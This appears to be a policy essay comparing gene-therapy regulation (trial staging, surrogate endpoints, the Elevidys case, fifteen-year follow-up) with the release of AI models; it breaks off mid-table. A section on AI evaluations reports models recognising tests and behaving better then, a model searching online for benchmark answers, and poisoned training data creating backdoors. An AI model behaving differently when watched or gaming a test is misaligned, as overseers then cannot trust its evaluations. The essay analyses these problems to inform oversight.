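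When adoption is irreversible, the value of learning in Gans's model is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share released in the first period. Learning has no value when x is 0, because nobody learns anything, or when x is 1, because nobody is left to protect. The table shows his results relative to a world in which no learning is possible. An optimist here is a regulator who expects the benefits to outweigh the harm on average.

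| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| As time passes | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose their assumption for simplicity, and they accept that early adoption might help people learn. The disagreement is therefore mostly about facts, which differ between products.

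How large a trial has to be depends on how the chance of detecting harm rises with the number of testers. The worked example assumes that a 5 per cent trial always reveals whether the product is harmful. Under Gans's assumption, the same trial would reveal a real harm only 5 per cent of the time, and the best policy would be to release the product to about three-quarters of people at once, for a net value of only about 1. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) allows for cases in between, where the chance of learning rises with the number of testers until it reaches certainty. The number needed depends on the product.

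Guerreiro and colleagues have the regulator skip the trial when release is irreversible, approve products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms, and forbid the rest. Skipping the trial seems wrong for gene therapy, because a trial can treat five patients irreversibly and leave everyone else untreated. It suits open-weight models better, since a developer can't reliably limit a release to 5 per cent of the world.

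### Which model fits which deployment

The open-weight model is closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's case, because release is irreversible and the developer can learn a good deal from tests beforehand. The developer can also offer the model as a hosted service for some months to learn from real use while recall is still possible. This won't show what people do once they can modify the weights, but the only downside is a delay.

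Gans's model fits the colonoscopy aid. Laboratory tests cannot show whether doctors lose skill over months of working with the software, so some hospitals have to use it to find out. They should know within a year or so, and they can switch it off if their doctors' unaided detection falls. Introducing it in some hospitals before others would also provide a comparison group.

The companion chatbot fits neither model well. As in Gans's model, a regulator can learn about its effects only if some teenagers use it. But withdrawing the chatbot would not reverse its effects on a teenager, and learning what they are may take ten years, whereas Gans's regulator can find out after a single period. Fast adoption could expose a whole generation before the first clear sign of harm. It is probably better to let a limited number of teenagers use the chatbot, follow them for a long time and expand access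 slowly.

Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar approach, which they call a regulatory sandbox. The regulator freely allows uses with low potential for damage and bans the more dangerous ones until a set date. It could, for instance, allow companion chatbots for adults and delay them for minors. But the regulator can learn little about adolescent development from adults' experience, so unless someone also runs a study with teenagers, it may know hardly more when the ban ends than when it began.

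### How gene therapy trials start small

Investigators test most new drugs first in healthy volunteers, but they rarely do this with gene therapies, because a healthy person would carry the risk for life and get no medical benefit. They usually begin with seriously ill patients who have no good alternative, as the Paris team did with boys who lacked a matched donor.

Gene therapy trials treat the first patients one at a time, days or weeks apart, so that researchers can stop before treating the next patient if one reacts badly. Patients enter in small groups, often of three to six. The first group usually receives a low dose, and a safety committee reviews the results before the next group receives a higher one.

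In a 2006 drug trial in London, investigators gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men within a couple of hours, and all six became critically ill the same day. If they had waited until the next morning to treat the second man, they would probably have harmed only one.

An interval of weeks is too short to reveal a leukaemia that takes three years to appear. Small groups also miss uncommon harms, however long the follow-up lasts. A group of five patients has an 83 per cent chance of including at least one eventual case of cancer if the true risk is six in 20, as in the SCID-X1 trials, but an 11 per cent chance if it is one in 43, as in the ADA-SCID patients.

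Treating the sickest patients first also makes the results harder to interpret. Investigators may not be able to tell a side effect from the disease, and some patients die before a late harm could appear. But starting small limits the number of people hurt by an unforeseen harm. If the original SCID-X1 vectors had been on general sale, far more children would have developed leukaemia.

### Staged access to AI models

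AI developers have begun to do something similar. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model intended to learn about its risks before wider deployment. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a product for this reason.

Governments have also asked for early access. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a sharp change of course. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that companies can decline and that the government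 gets no power to approve or block a launch.

Staged access is good at finding harms that appear quickly. A provider can give a model to thousands of people in a week, so it can find problems too rare to appear among five patients in a gene therapy trial. Thirty days is also long enough for skilled testers to learn a lot about whether a model can break into computer networks.

Adding users does not make slow harms appear sooner. If 365,000 people use a chatbot for one day, their total use equals that of 1,000 people over a year, but only the smaller group can reveal a harm that takes six months to develop. Early testers also tend to be adults, often security specialists, who are unlikely to grow attached to the product the way a lonely fourteen-year-old might.

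The product may also change before researchers learn whether it causes late harms. According to Fast Company's *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug*, Anthropic once shipped two major Claude releases within ten weeks. A teenager who uses a companion chatbot for three years may talk to a dozen models under the same name, and researchers would struggle to tell which one caused a harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues' case for limited testing has a related weakness. They assume that the harm seen in the short run is a noisy but, on average, correct measure of the long-run harm. But a harm with long latency doesn't show up in early data, so those data always underestimate it, and recruiting more testers doesn't correct the error.

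### Should frontier AI need approval before release?

Under the American order, AI companies decide for themselves whether to wait, whereas drug companies need approval before they can sell a product. Since 2023, a number of researchers, politicians and AI executives have suggested a similar requirement for frontier AI. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, examined the idea in a draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he later developed with Carson Ezell. He defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a company to run experiments on a product before selling it, and can refuse permission based on the results.

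Carpenter finds that several conditions which make this work for medicines may be missing in AI:

- **Defining the product.** A drug is a particular molecule, and every dose is alike. Anyone can cheaply adapt an AI model, and it is unclear which adaptations count as new products. A broad definition would swamp the regulator, while a narrow one would let dangerous models through.
- **Deep uncertainty.** Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can count them. No comparable list exists for the worst harms from AI, so nobody can attach reliable probabilities to them.
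- **Transmissible risk.** The side effects of most drugs stay with the patient. Harm from an AI model can spread to other people and across borders, so strict rules in one country protect its people poorly if developers can move to a more lenient one.
- **Many actors.** Approval is easier to enforce on a limited number of known companies, with doctors and insurers also watching how people use the product. AI may come to have many small developers working out of sight, and the organisations that deploy a model are often not the ones that built it.

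*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic on several of these points. It argues that few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, which already cost more than $100 million each, and that these organisations all develop them in much the same way. Its proposed scheme borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs. A company would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the company may deploy it and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

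The scheme addresses the problem of many actors fairly well for models built from scratch, at least for companies within the regulator's reach. It handles adaptation less well, because a computing threshold doesn't settle whether a heavily retrained version such as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a new certificate. It also doesn't remove the deep uncertainty, and *Certified Safe* itself names writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main challenges. These are the hardest parts for late harms, because a company can't test before release for an effect that takes ten years to develop.

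Most later proposals would change what the regulator approves, or when. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that models change too quickly to be the basis of regulation and that governments should instead oversee the companies that make them, including their internal models and safety practices. That would avoid arguments about which versions count as new products, but it would not cover people outside the company who modify published weights.

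*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing regulation in steps. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need permission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a licensing law would survive constitutional challenge in the United States and could be more flexible than older regimes if Congress left the detailed rules to agencies.

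Guerreiro and colleagues make an economic argument for regulatory approval. The usual remedy for harm to others is to make the company pay for it. But developers tend to be more optimistic than the public about their products, and one who believes a model is harmless expects to pay nothing and releases it. Limited liability weakens the incentive further, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. In their economic model, the regulator does better by requiring a limited test before deciding on full release. The argument is strong for harms that a test can reveal, but it has little bearing on harms that emerge more slowly.

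The United States has so far declined to take this approach. In July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of trust in institutions, but such evidence will be hard to provide while the tests are secret.

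Carpenter does not reject approval for AI, but he suggests that governments try regulation itself in small steps, beginning with registration and reports of harm. American drug law developed this way. From 1906 the government could remove a bad medicine only after it was on sale. From 1938 companies had to show that a drug was safe before selling it, and from 1962 they also had to prove that it worked. Carpenter thinks AI rules may be easier to reverse than drug rules, because fewer institutions have grown up around them. The 1938 law, however, followed more than 100 deaths from a poisonous medicine. Inspectors could collect the remaining bottles, but a government that waits for a similar disaster with an open-weight model will not be able to collect the copies people have already downloaded.

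### Who takes the risk and who gets the benefit

The parents of the boys in the SCID-X1 trials accepted a serious and partly unknown risk on behalf of children who also stood to benefit from the treatment. Medical ethics allows a dying patient to take a risk that would be unacceptable for a healthy person, and this is much of the reason early release is tolerated in gene therapy.

AI risks often fall on people who did not agree to them and do not benefit from them, such as the victims of a fraud committed with an open-weight model. Guerreiro and colleagues note that people can avoid harm from their own use of a product by not buying it, but cannot avoid harm from other people's use.

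A teenager with a companion chatbot benefits from it but is poorly placed to judge a risk to her own adult life. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when users overlook harm to themselves, a developer can charge more and releases the product too widely. The colonoscopy aid is closest to ordinary medicine, because patients who agree to the examination also benefit from the software. But a doctor's loss of skill may harm other patients later.

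Suppose the developer in the worked example collects the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of any loss. Releasing now is then worth 18 to the developer (20 minus 2), and waiting for a clear answer is worth 9. The developer will release at once, although society would gain by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same result for a whole economy, where companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the new technology too early.

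Even the figure for society adds one person's gains to another person's losses as if both fell on the same person. A patient may reasonably accept a gamble that only breaks even on average, because the alternative is worse and the choice is hers, but a developer has no right to accept such a gamble for strangers. When the people at risk cannot be asked, a regulator should require the benefit to clearly exceed the expected harm before allowing an irreversible release, and should be more willing to insist on waiting than it would be for a dying patient.

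## Approving on early measures that stand in for later outcomes

A surrogate endpoint lets a regulator decide before anyone knows the real outcome, and some surrogates work well. By relying on the level of HIV in patients' blood, the FDA approved effective drugs much sooner than it could have by counting deaths. Other surrogates have misled doctors for years, and it is hard to tell beforehand which surrogates are reliable.

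### What makes a surrogate valid

In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. Its investigators chose patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and gave about half of them a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, made death more likely even though they suppressed the extra beats. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

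So a correlation between the measure and the outcome is not enough. A surrogate is valid for a treatment if the treatment's effect on the early measure predicts its effect on the real outcome. The biostatistician Ross Prentice turned this idea into a formal test in 1989. In plain words, his criteria are:

1. The treatment changes the early measure.
2. The treatment changes the real outcome.
3. The early measure predicts the real outcome.
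4. Among patients with the same early measure, those who had the treatment do no better or worse than those who did not.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. It fails if the treatment also affects the outcome in a way the measure doesn't capture, as the heart drugs did by causing dangerous rhythms of their own. It can also fail if the measure only reflects how ill a patient is.

In a hypothetical muscle disease, half the affected boys have a mild form, with a high level of a certain protein and a 10 per cent chance of losing the ability to walk within five years. The other half have a severe form, with a low level of the protein and a 60 per cent chance. A new treatment raises the protein in 40 of every 50 severe cases but has no effect on the muscles.

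| | 100 untreated boys | 100 treated boys |
|---|---|---|
| High protein level | 50, of whom 5 stop walking | 90, of whom 29 stop walking |
| Low protein level | 50, of whom 30 stop walking | 10, of whom 6 stop walking |
| Total who stop walking | 35 | 35 |

Someone who had studied only untreated boys would expect 15 of the 100 treated boys to stop walking (10 per cent of the 90 with a high protein level, plus 60 per cent of the other 10). In fact, 35 do, the same number as without treatment. The protein still correlates with the outcome among the treated boys, since 32 per cent of those with a high level stop walking, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. But it fails the fourth criterion, because among boys with a high level, 32 per cent of the treated stop walking, compared with 10 per cent of the untreated.

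Researchers can check the fourth criterion only in a trial that measures the real outcome, which is the kind of trial the surrogate was meant to replace. Statisticians therefore prefer to compare many completed trials to see whether the treatments that changed the surrogate most also helped patients most. Dozens of such trials exist for blood pressure drugs, but there may be fewer than two for a gene therapy that treats a rare disease.

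### Accelerated approval and the 2022 reform

American law lets the FDA approve a product for a serious disease using a surrogate that has not been validated. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, the measure only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. For Skysona, a gene therapy for a childhood brain disease, the FDA accepted an intermediate result, patients' condition after two years. The company has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the product if the trial fails.

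For a long time, the requirement to confirm a drug's benefit after accelerated approval was weak. A company already selling a drug had little reason to hurry a trial that might take it off the market, and patients had little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. Even after a trial clearly failed, removing the drug could take years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

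Congress strengthened the accelerated approval system in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and they break the law if they fail to pursue it diligently. The FDA also has a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft on treatments for very small groups of patients, confirms that the agency generally intends to require that confirmatory trials be underway before accelerated approval.

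The reform helps less with gene therapy than with ordinary drugs. Withdrawing a gene therapy protects only people who have not yet had the infusion, so every patient treated before the confirmatory result has taken a permanent risk based on a surrogate measure.

### Elevidys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that almost always affects boys. Their muscle cells lack a protective protein called dystrophin. Most patients lose the ability to walk in adolescence and later develop life-threatening heart and breathing problems. The dystrophin gene is about three times as long as an AAV vector can carry, so the American company Sarepta Therapeutics used a shortened gene that makes a smaller protein called micro-dystrophin. Its product, Elevidys, is given in a single infusion.

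Some evidence supported using micro-dystrophin as a surrogate. *Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy*, a 2026 review, likens it to the shortened dystrophin of people with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease. *Microdystrophin Expression as a Surrogate Endpoint for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy Clinical Trials* argued in 2023 that the protein reached the right place in muscle cells and bound to dystrophin's usual partner proteins. It also described three boys who had received a high dose of a similar product and whose movement scores held steady for 18 months, when boys with Duchenne typically decline. This last result is weak evidence because it comes from only three boys, with no control group.

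FDA staff questioned whether micro-dystrophin could predict benefit in at least four meetings with Sarepta, starting in December 2018, according to Citeline's *Elevidys Clinical Development*. A commentary from Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy (2023) pointed out that nobody knew how much of the protein a boy would need, or whether it would help him at all.

Unlike the extra heartbeats, micro-dystrophin does not occur in untreated boys, so researchers could not check whether untreated patients with more of it did better. A high level shows that the vector has delivered its gene and that the muscle is using it. Both are necessary for the treatment to work, but they don't guarantee that it will.

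In 2023 three FDA review teams recommended rejecting Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled them, as BioPharma Dive reported, and in June the FDA granted accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could walk. The physician David Rind thought the agency might have stretched the meaning of a surrogate outcome, according to Medical Brief's *FDA accelerated approval for Duchenne drug questioned*. Marks told Sarepta that the design of the confirmatory trial, EMBARK, might not allow it to confirm a benefit in four- and five-year-olds, according to Citeline's *Elevidys’ Age-Restricted Indication Not Negotiable, CBER’s Peter Marks Told Sarepta*.

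EMBARK met the main requirement of the 2022 reform, because its investigators had finished enrolling boys nine months before the approval. They stopped collecting data for the main analysis on 13 September 2023, less than three months after the approval. A short delay would have let the FDA see the trial's main results before deciding.

*AAV gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (Mendell, Muntoni and McDonald, 2024) reports that result. The investigators randomly assigned 125 boys aged four to seven to Elevidys or a placebo. The main endpoint was the change after a year in the North Star Ambulatory Assessment, which scores 17 movements from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 34 points.

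| Measure | Elevidys | Placebo | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in North Star score (main endpoint) | +2.57 | +1.92 | 0.65 (−0.45 to 1.74) |
| Change in time to rise from the floor, seconds | −0.27 | +0.37 | −0.64 (−1.06 to −0.23) |
| Change in time to walk or run 10 metres, seconds | −0.34 | +0.08 | −0.42 (−0.71 to −0.13) |
| Change in time to walk or run 100 metres, seconds | −6.57 | −3.28 | −3.29 (−8.28 to 1.70) |
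| Micro-dystrophin at 12 weeks, relative to normal dystrophin | 34.29% | 0% | |

The treatment raised the surrogate protein from nothing to about a third of its normal level, but the boys' movement scores improved by an amount that chance could easily explain (P = 0.2441). The protein level also varied greatly among the 31 boys who had biopsies.

Elevidys may still help despite this result. Treated boys got up from the floor faster, and a planned analysis that combined six measures of movement favoured the treatment (P = 0.0044). But when a trial misses its main endpoint, its other results can only suggest a benefit, and Mendell and colleagues accept that they cannot claim statistical significance for them. One year may also have been too short. Boys of this age are often still gaining skills, as the placebo group did, so a treatment that slows later decline might not yet have had much effect.

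Longer follow-up has not settled the matter, because the placebo group received Elevidys in the trial's second year. After that, investigators had to compare treated boys with patients from outside the trial. AJMC's *EMBARK 2 Delandistrogene Moxeparvovec Shows Sustained Benefits in DMD* reports that these comparisons favoured the treatment, and quotes investigator Craig McDonald, who expects the gap to widen. He may be right, but outside patients can differ from trial patients in ways that statistical adjustment misses.

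BioSpace's *Sarepta Fails Confirmatory Trial for DMD Therapy, Still Eyes Label Expansion* reports that the company announced the missed endpoint and its plan to seek a wider approval at the same time. The FDA granted a wider approval in June 2024. According to BioPharma Dive, three review teams and two top officials recommended rejection, and Marks overruled them again. The FDA gave traditional approval, which does not depend on a further trial to confirm the benefit, for patients aged four and over who could walk. It gave accelerated approval, still based on micro-dystrophin, for those who could no longer walk. Public Citizen, a consumer group that criticised the decision, says the protein had also failed to predict benefit in another Duchenne trial.

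So the FDA relied on the surrogate for a group of patients EMBARK had not studied, even though the trial had failed to support the surrogate in the patients it did study. Two treated patients who could no longer walk then died of acute liver failure. Both were hospitalized less than two months after the infusion. In June 2025 Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys in the United States for patients who could not walk. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta first refused, then paused shipments for about a week, until the FDA agreed that patients who could walk could receive the treatment again.

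A surrogate for benefit does not measure harms that arise by another route, so muscle biopsies could not have revealed the risk to the liver. There was some warning in EMBARK, where about 41 per cent of treated boys had raised liver enzymes, though all recovered. The treated boys weighed 21 kilograms on average. Because doctors set the dose by weight, a teenager of 60 kilograms would receive nearly three times as much vector, which may be part of the reason older patients fared worse.

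In November 2025 the FDA added its most serious kind of warning to Elevidys's label and removed patients who cannot walk from the approval (FDA, 2025). It also ordered Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year, but that study is about liver injury and won't show whether boys walk for longer. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee had recommended against approval (Particle.news, *FDA Adds Boxed Warning to Elevidys, Narrows Use to Ambulatory Patients*). By July 2026 sales were falling and competitors were approaching (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*). Three years after the first approval, Elevidys was still on the American market, and doctors still disagreed about whether it worked.

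Boys who received Elevidys on the basis of the surrogate may be unable to take a better AAV treatment if one arrives, even if Elevidys did them no direct harm. An infusion of AAV leaves a patient with antibodies against the vector, and these would probably prevent a second infusion of the same or a similar one. EMBARK excluded 23 boys because they already had too many such antibodies.

### Approving with less evidence from patients

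The FDA has since moved towards accepting less prior evidence for very rare genetic diseases. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* recounts that in May 2025 scientists reported making a gene-editing treatment within a few months for a single baby with a deadly metabolic disorder. They said it appeared to be working, but a treatment made for one patient cannot be tested in a randomised trial.

Under the FDA's February 2026 draft, a developer could instead identify the exact genetic fault, design a treatment for it, show that the treatment reached its target, and compare the patient's progress with the known course of the untreated disease. One small trial could then be enough for approval if other evidence, including laboratory data, supports it. That trial may also be the first in humans.

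On 27 October 2026 the FDA followed this with a draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on editing products that come in many versions. A typical gene editor combines an enzyme that changes DNA with a guide RNA, a short molecule that directs the enzyme to one place in the genome. Patients with the same disease often have different mutations in the same gene, so one editor may need many guides. The proposal has become known as "plug and play", the name used in Jensen (2026), *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*.

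*One BLA, Multiple Variants*, from the Michigan industry association MichBio, explains how the FDA's draft would work. A developer would define in advance which parts of the treatment may vary and by how much. Within those limits, the FDA would treat a new guide as a manufacturing change instead of a new product. The developer would still have to test each combination of guide and enzyme in the laboratory for unintended edits, but would not need a new clinical trial for each one if the existing evidence was good enough. Changes beyond the limits would need the FDA's prior approval, and a fundamental change could need a new application. The draft is not binding, and the FDA took comments on it until 27 November.

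Those who want earlier access argue that these diseases can kill or disable a child before a conventional trial could start, and that a separate application for every mutation would cost more than a developer could recover from a handful of patients. Without the change, many of these treatments would not exist. Their scientific argument is also reasonable. There is a more direct reason to expect an editor that restores the normal gene to work than a vector that supplies a shortened substitute. And if several guides have already helped patients, the developer has some evidence that successful editing leads to recovery.

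Those who want more proof mostly object to how far the approach might spread. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support it for diseases with one or a few patients, where the draft asks developers to explain why a randomised trial is infeasible. But they point out that FDA leaders have publicly discussed using it for common diseases too, and they want the final guidance to rule out lowering standards inappropriately. MichBio, which is broadly favourable, cautions that the October draft doesn't establish that laboratory findings predict how patients will do.

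Fernandez Lynch and Joffe seem right about the limits. A single patient's recovery is convincing when every untreated patient gets steadily worse. It would have been far less convincing in Duchenne, where the disease progresses at different speeds and even the boys on placebo improved over a year. Late harm is also hard to assess, because the laboratory check for unintended edits is itself a surrogate for cancers that might take years to appear. Each guide is used in only a few patients, so nobody will detect an excess of cancer unless developers pool their records.

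### AI evaluations as surrogates

AI developers also use early measures to decide whether to release a model. They run evaluations, which are scored sets of tasks or test conversations, and the score stands in for what will happen once people use the model. FDA staff asked Sarepta whether its measure predicted any benefit to patients, and a regulator could similarly ask AI developers whether their scores predict harm.

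| Deployment | Typical early measure | Outcome it stands for | Does improving the measure reduce the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Success at hacking tasks, or refusal of harmful requests | Crimes committed with the model | Unknown |
| Companion chatbot | Share of unsafe replies in test conversations | Users' relationships and mental health as adults | Unknown |
| Colonoscopy aid | Polyps found with the aid switched on | Bowel cancers prevented | Some indirect evidence |
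| Colonoscopy aid | The same | Doctors' skill without the aid | No, and it may hide a loss |

Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on one test by about a tenth. Nobody can say whether that will prevent a tenth of the attacks criminals would have made with the model, or none of them, because an attacker who fails at one target can try another.

A test of ability is still more informative than a test of refusal. If a model cannot break into a network even with expert help and several attempts, it is unlikely to help an amateur do so. A low score is therefore useful evidence of safety, as long as the testers tried hard. A high score shows that harm is possible, but not how much will follow. A high refusal rate shows only how the model responded to the requests tested, and fine-tuning can undo those refusals.

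The colonoscopy aid has the best evidence of the three, and it illustrates the difference between a correlate and a valid surrogate. In 2014 Douglas Corley and colleagues examined more than 300,000 colonoscopies by 136 doctors. They calculated each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one polyp of the kind that can become cancer. Each additional percentage point in that rate was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of a later bowel cancer.

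Software that raises the detection rate by five points could cut cancers by much less than the roughly 15 per cent that comparisons between doctors suggest. Doctors with high rates may also be slower and more careful, and find the dangerous growths that others miss. Software raises the rate largely by marking very small polyps, most of which would never have become cancer. Only a study that counts cancers can show how large the benefit is.

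### Why AI tests are harder to trust

A vector's behaviour in a patient's cells depends on the cells' biology, not on whether a trial is under way, but AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In 2026 researchers saw models remark during an evaluation that the situation looked artificial. In some cases newer models behaved better than older ones but also mentioned being tested more often, so testers are unsure how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

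Suppose a model behaves badly in 10 per cent of risky situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will see bad behaviour in 2 per cent of them. If the next version recognises 95 per cent, they will see it in 0.5 per cent. The score has improved fourfold, but users are no safer. This is an extreme case, since a model may recognise a test and behave no differently, but testers cannot tell it from a real improvement by the score alone. They can build more realistic scenarios, and providers can compare test results with how hosted models behave in use. The comparison is more convincing, but it is possible only after release.

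A developer can also train a model on examples that resemble the test questions, which can raise its score without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Micro-dystrophin partly shares this problem, because Sarepta designed its vector to make muscle produce the protein that the FDA measured. But Sarepta needed years to develop and try one design, whereas an AI developer can adjust a model and repeat a test many times in a week. A model can also undermine a test without anyone intending it, as Kimi K3 did when it searched online for a benchmark's answers. Regulators could limit the problem by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often, though this would make it harder to compare models over time.

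Screening misses some faults. Researchers showed in 2026 that training data can pass a safety check and still make a model trained on it behave badly. Others found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once someone adds harmless data to it. A clean result may therefore mean only that the check tested for the wrong thing. Both groups produced these faults deliberately, so their results don't show how often such faults arise by accident.

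The last difference is that AI products change faster. Every treated boy in EMBARK received the same product, and Sarepta was still selling it when the results came out, whereas an AI provider may replace its model several times during a two-year study. The FDA's plug-and-play draft suggests a partial answer, which is to agree in advance which changes a result will cover. The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices do this, and it would suit a colonoscopy aid that gets a routine update. It would work less well for general-purpose models, because further training can change almost anything a model does, whereas changing a guide RNA leaves the rest of the editor as it was.

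### What confirmatory studies would look like

For the companion chatbot, researchers could recruit teenagers who are about to start using it, with their parents' consent, and randomly assign them to begin now or in a year. They would record how much time each group spends with friends, how lonely its members feel and whether they can stop using the chatbot without distress. A second trial could compare the full product with a version that has time limits or no romantic roles. It could run for longer because every participant would have access to some version of the chatbot.

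A study of this harm would need a manageable number of participants. If 10 per cent of teenagers would become seriously isolated without the chatbot and 13 per cent with it, a study would need about 1,800 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Allowing for 30 per cent of participants dropping out brings the total to about 5,000, which a popular service could recruit in days. Researchers should compare teenagers who have access to the chatbot, including any updates the provider makes during the study, with teenagers who don't.

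Such a study would still take years to follow its participants into adulthood, but it could test the surrogates sooner. If teenagers who withdraw from their friends in the first six months are still isolated three years later, and if changes to the chatbot that prevent the early withdrawal also prevent the later isolation, regulators would have a measure they could use for the next product. In line with the 2022 reform, the provider should have this study under way before it opens the chatbot to teenagers generally. If the results were bad, a regulator could end teenagers' access. Accelerated approval would then work about as well as it does for gene therapy, protecting later users but not the first.

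The colonoscopy aid needs two studies of very different sizes. To test whether doctors lose skill, hospitals could introduce the software in random order and hold regular sessions with it switched off. Detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 30 to 25 per cent would take roughly 1,250 unaided examinations by doctors who use the software and as many by doctors who don't, and more in practice because examinations by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. A large hospital network could finish this study within a year or two.

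Counting cancers is much harder. Suppose 3 in 1,000 patients develop bowel cancer in the years after an examination that found nothing serious, and the software cuts this to 2.4. A trial would need about 117,000 patients in each group to detect the improvement reliably, which is why regulators rely on polyp counts. A national screening programme could still run such a trial by assigning clinics at random and linking their patients to cancer records. Meanwhile, a regulator could approve the aid on polyp counts and require the smaller study of doctors' skill as a condition of approval.

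No equivalent exists for the open-weight model. Researchers cannot assign some people to a world where criminals have the model and others to a world where criminals don't. Researchers also have no list of users, and victims rarely know which model an attacker used. If fraud rises in the year after a release, rival models, cheaper computing and better reporting could each explain the increase. Staged access before release provides evidence only about a model that its provider still controls.

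Accelerated approval makes sense because the regulator can withdraw it. Published model weights cannot be recalled, so even a perfect follow-up study would come too late to affect the regulator's decision as EMBARK should have. A developer who wants to publish weights is therefore asking for final approval on surrogate evidence alone. The regulator should rely on what the model can do after determined outsiders have retrained it, and treat the refusal rate as almost no evidence.

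## Following exposed people for years

A regulator that approves a gene therapy on early evidence has to learn about late harms from the people who have already received it, so someone must follow them for years after the trial ends. The FDA has set out in some detail how sponsors should do this, and the cancers that followed treatment with one product, Skysona, show what shorter follow-up would have missed. AI companies have no comparable duty to their users, although researchers have begun small studies of a similar kind.

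### The fifteen-year schedule

The FDA expects every trial participant who receives a product with a risk of late harm to join the follow-up study, after giving consent. Investigators first record each patient's earlier illnesses so that they can later tell a new disorder from an old one. For an integrating vector, the schedule is as follows.

| | Years 1 to 5 | Years 6 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Physical examination at least once a year | Visit, telephone call or questionnaire at least once a year |
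| Test for the vector's DNA, usually in blood | At least every six months | At least once a year, until none is detectable |
| What investigators record | New cancers and blood disorders; new or worsening neurological and autoimmune disorders; infections the product may have caused; other medicines and anything else that can damage DNA | Late harms, plus whatever earlier results suggest checking |

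If at least 1 per cent of the sampled cells carry the vector, investigators also check where it has inserted to see whether the descendants of one modified cell are outgrowing the rest. Such growth doesn't always lead to cancer, but it raises the risk. The FDA therefore recommends another test within three months, and close monitoring if the pattern persists.

After the trial, most patients go home to doctors who were not involved in it. The FDA suggests giving patients a wallet card with the investigators' contact details and asking their local doctors to report new illnesses. The consent form should also state that investigators may request an autopsy if the patient dies.

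Consent becomes harder when the patient is a child. The boys in the Skysona trials had a median age of six, so a typical patient turns 18 twelve years into a fifteen-year study that his parents agreed to. FDA's *Postapproval Methods to Capture Safety and Efficacy Data* (2025), a draft, says sponsors will need his own consent when he becomes an adult and should plan for his move from a children's doctor to one who treats adults. He may refuse, since follow-up is voluntary and participants can withdraw at any time, as SCGE's *Long-Term Follow-Up*, a guide from an American genome-editing research programme, explains.

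### What Skysona's follow-up found

Skysona treats cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease in which inflammation destroys the insulation around nerve fibres in a boy's brain. Doctors collect his blood stem cells, add a working gene with a lentiviral vector and return the cells after strong chemotherapy. The vector appears to have caused cancer even though it has the self-inactivating design that developers adopted after the SCID-X1 leukaemias.

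| Date | Trial patients with blood cancer | Time from treatment to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 (approval) | 3 of 67 (4%) | |
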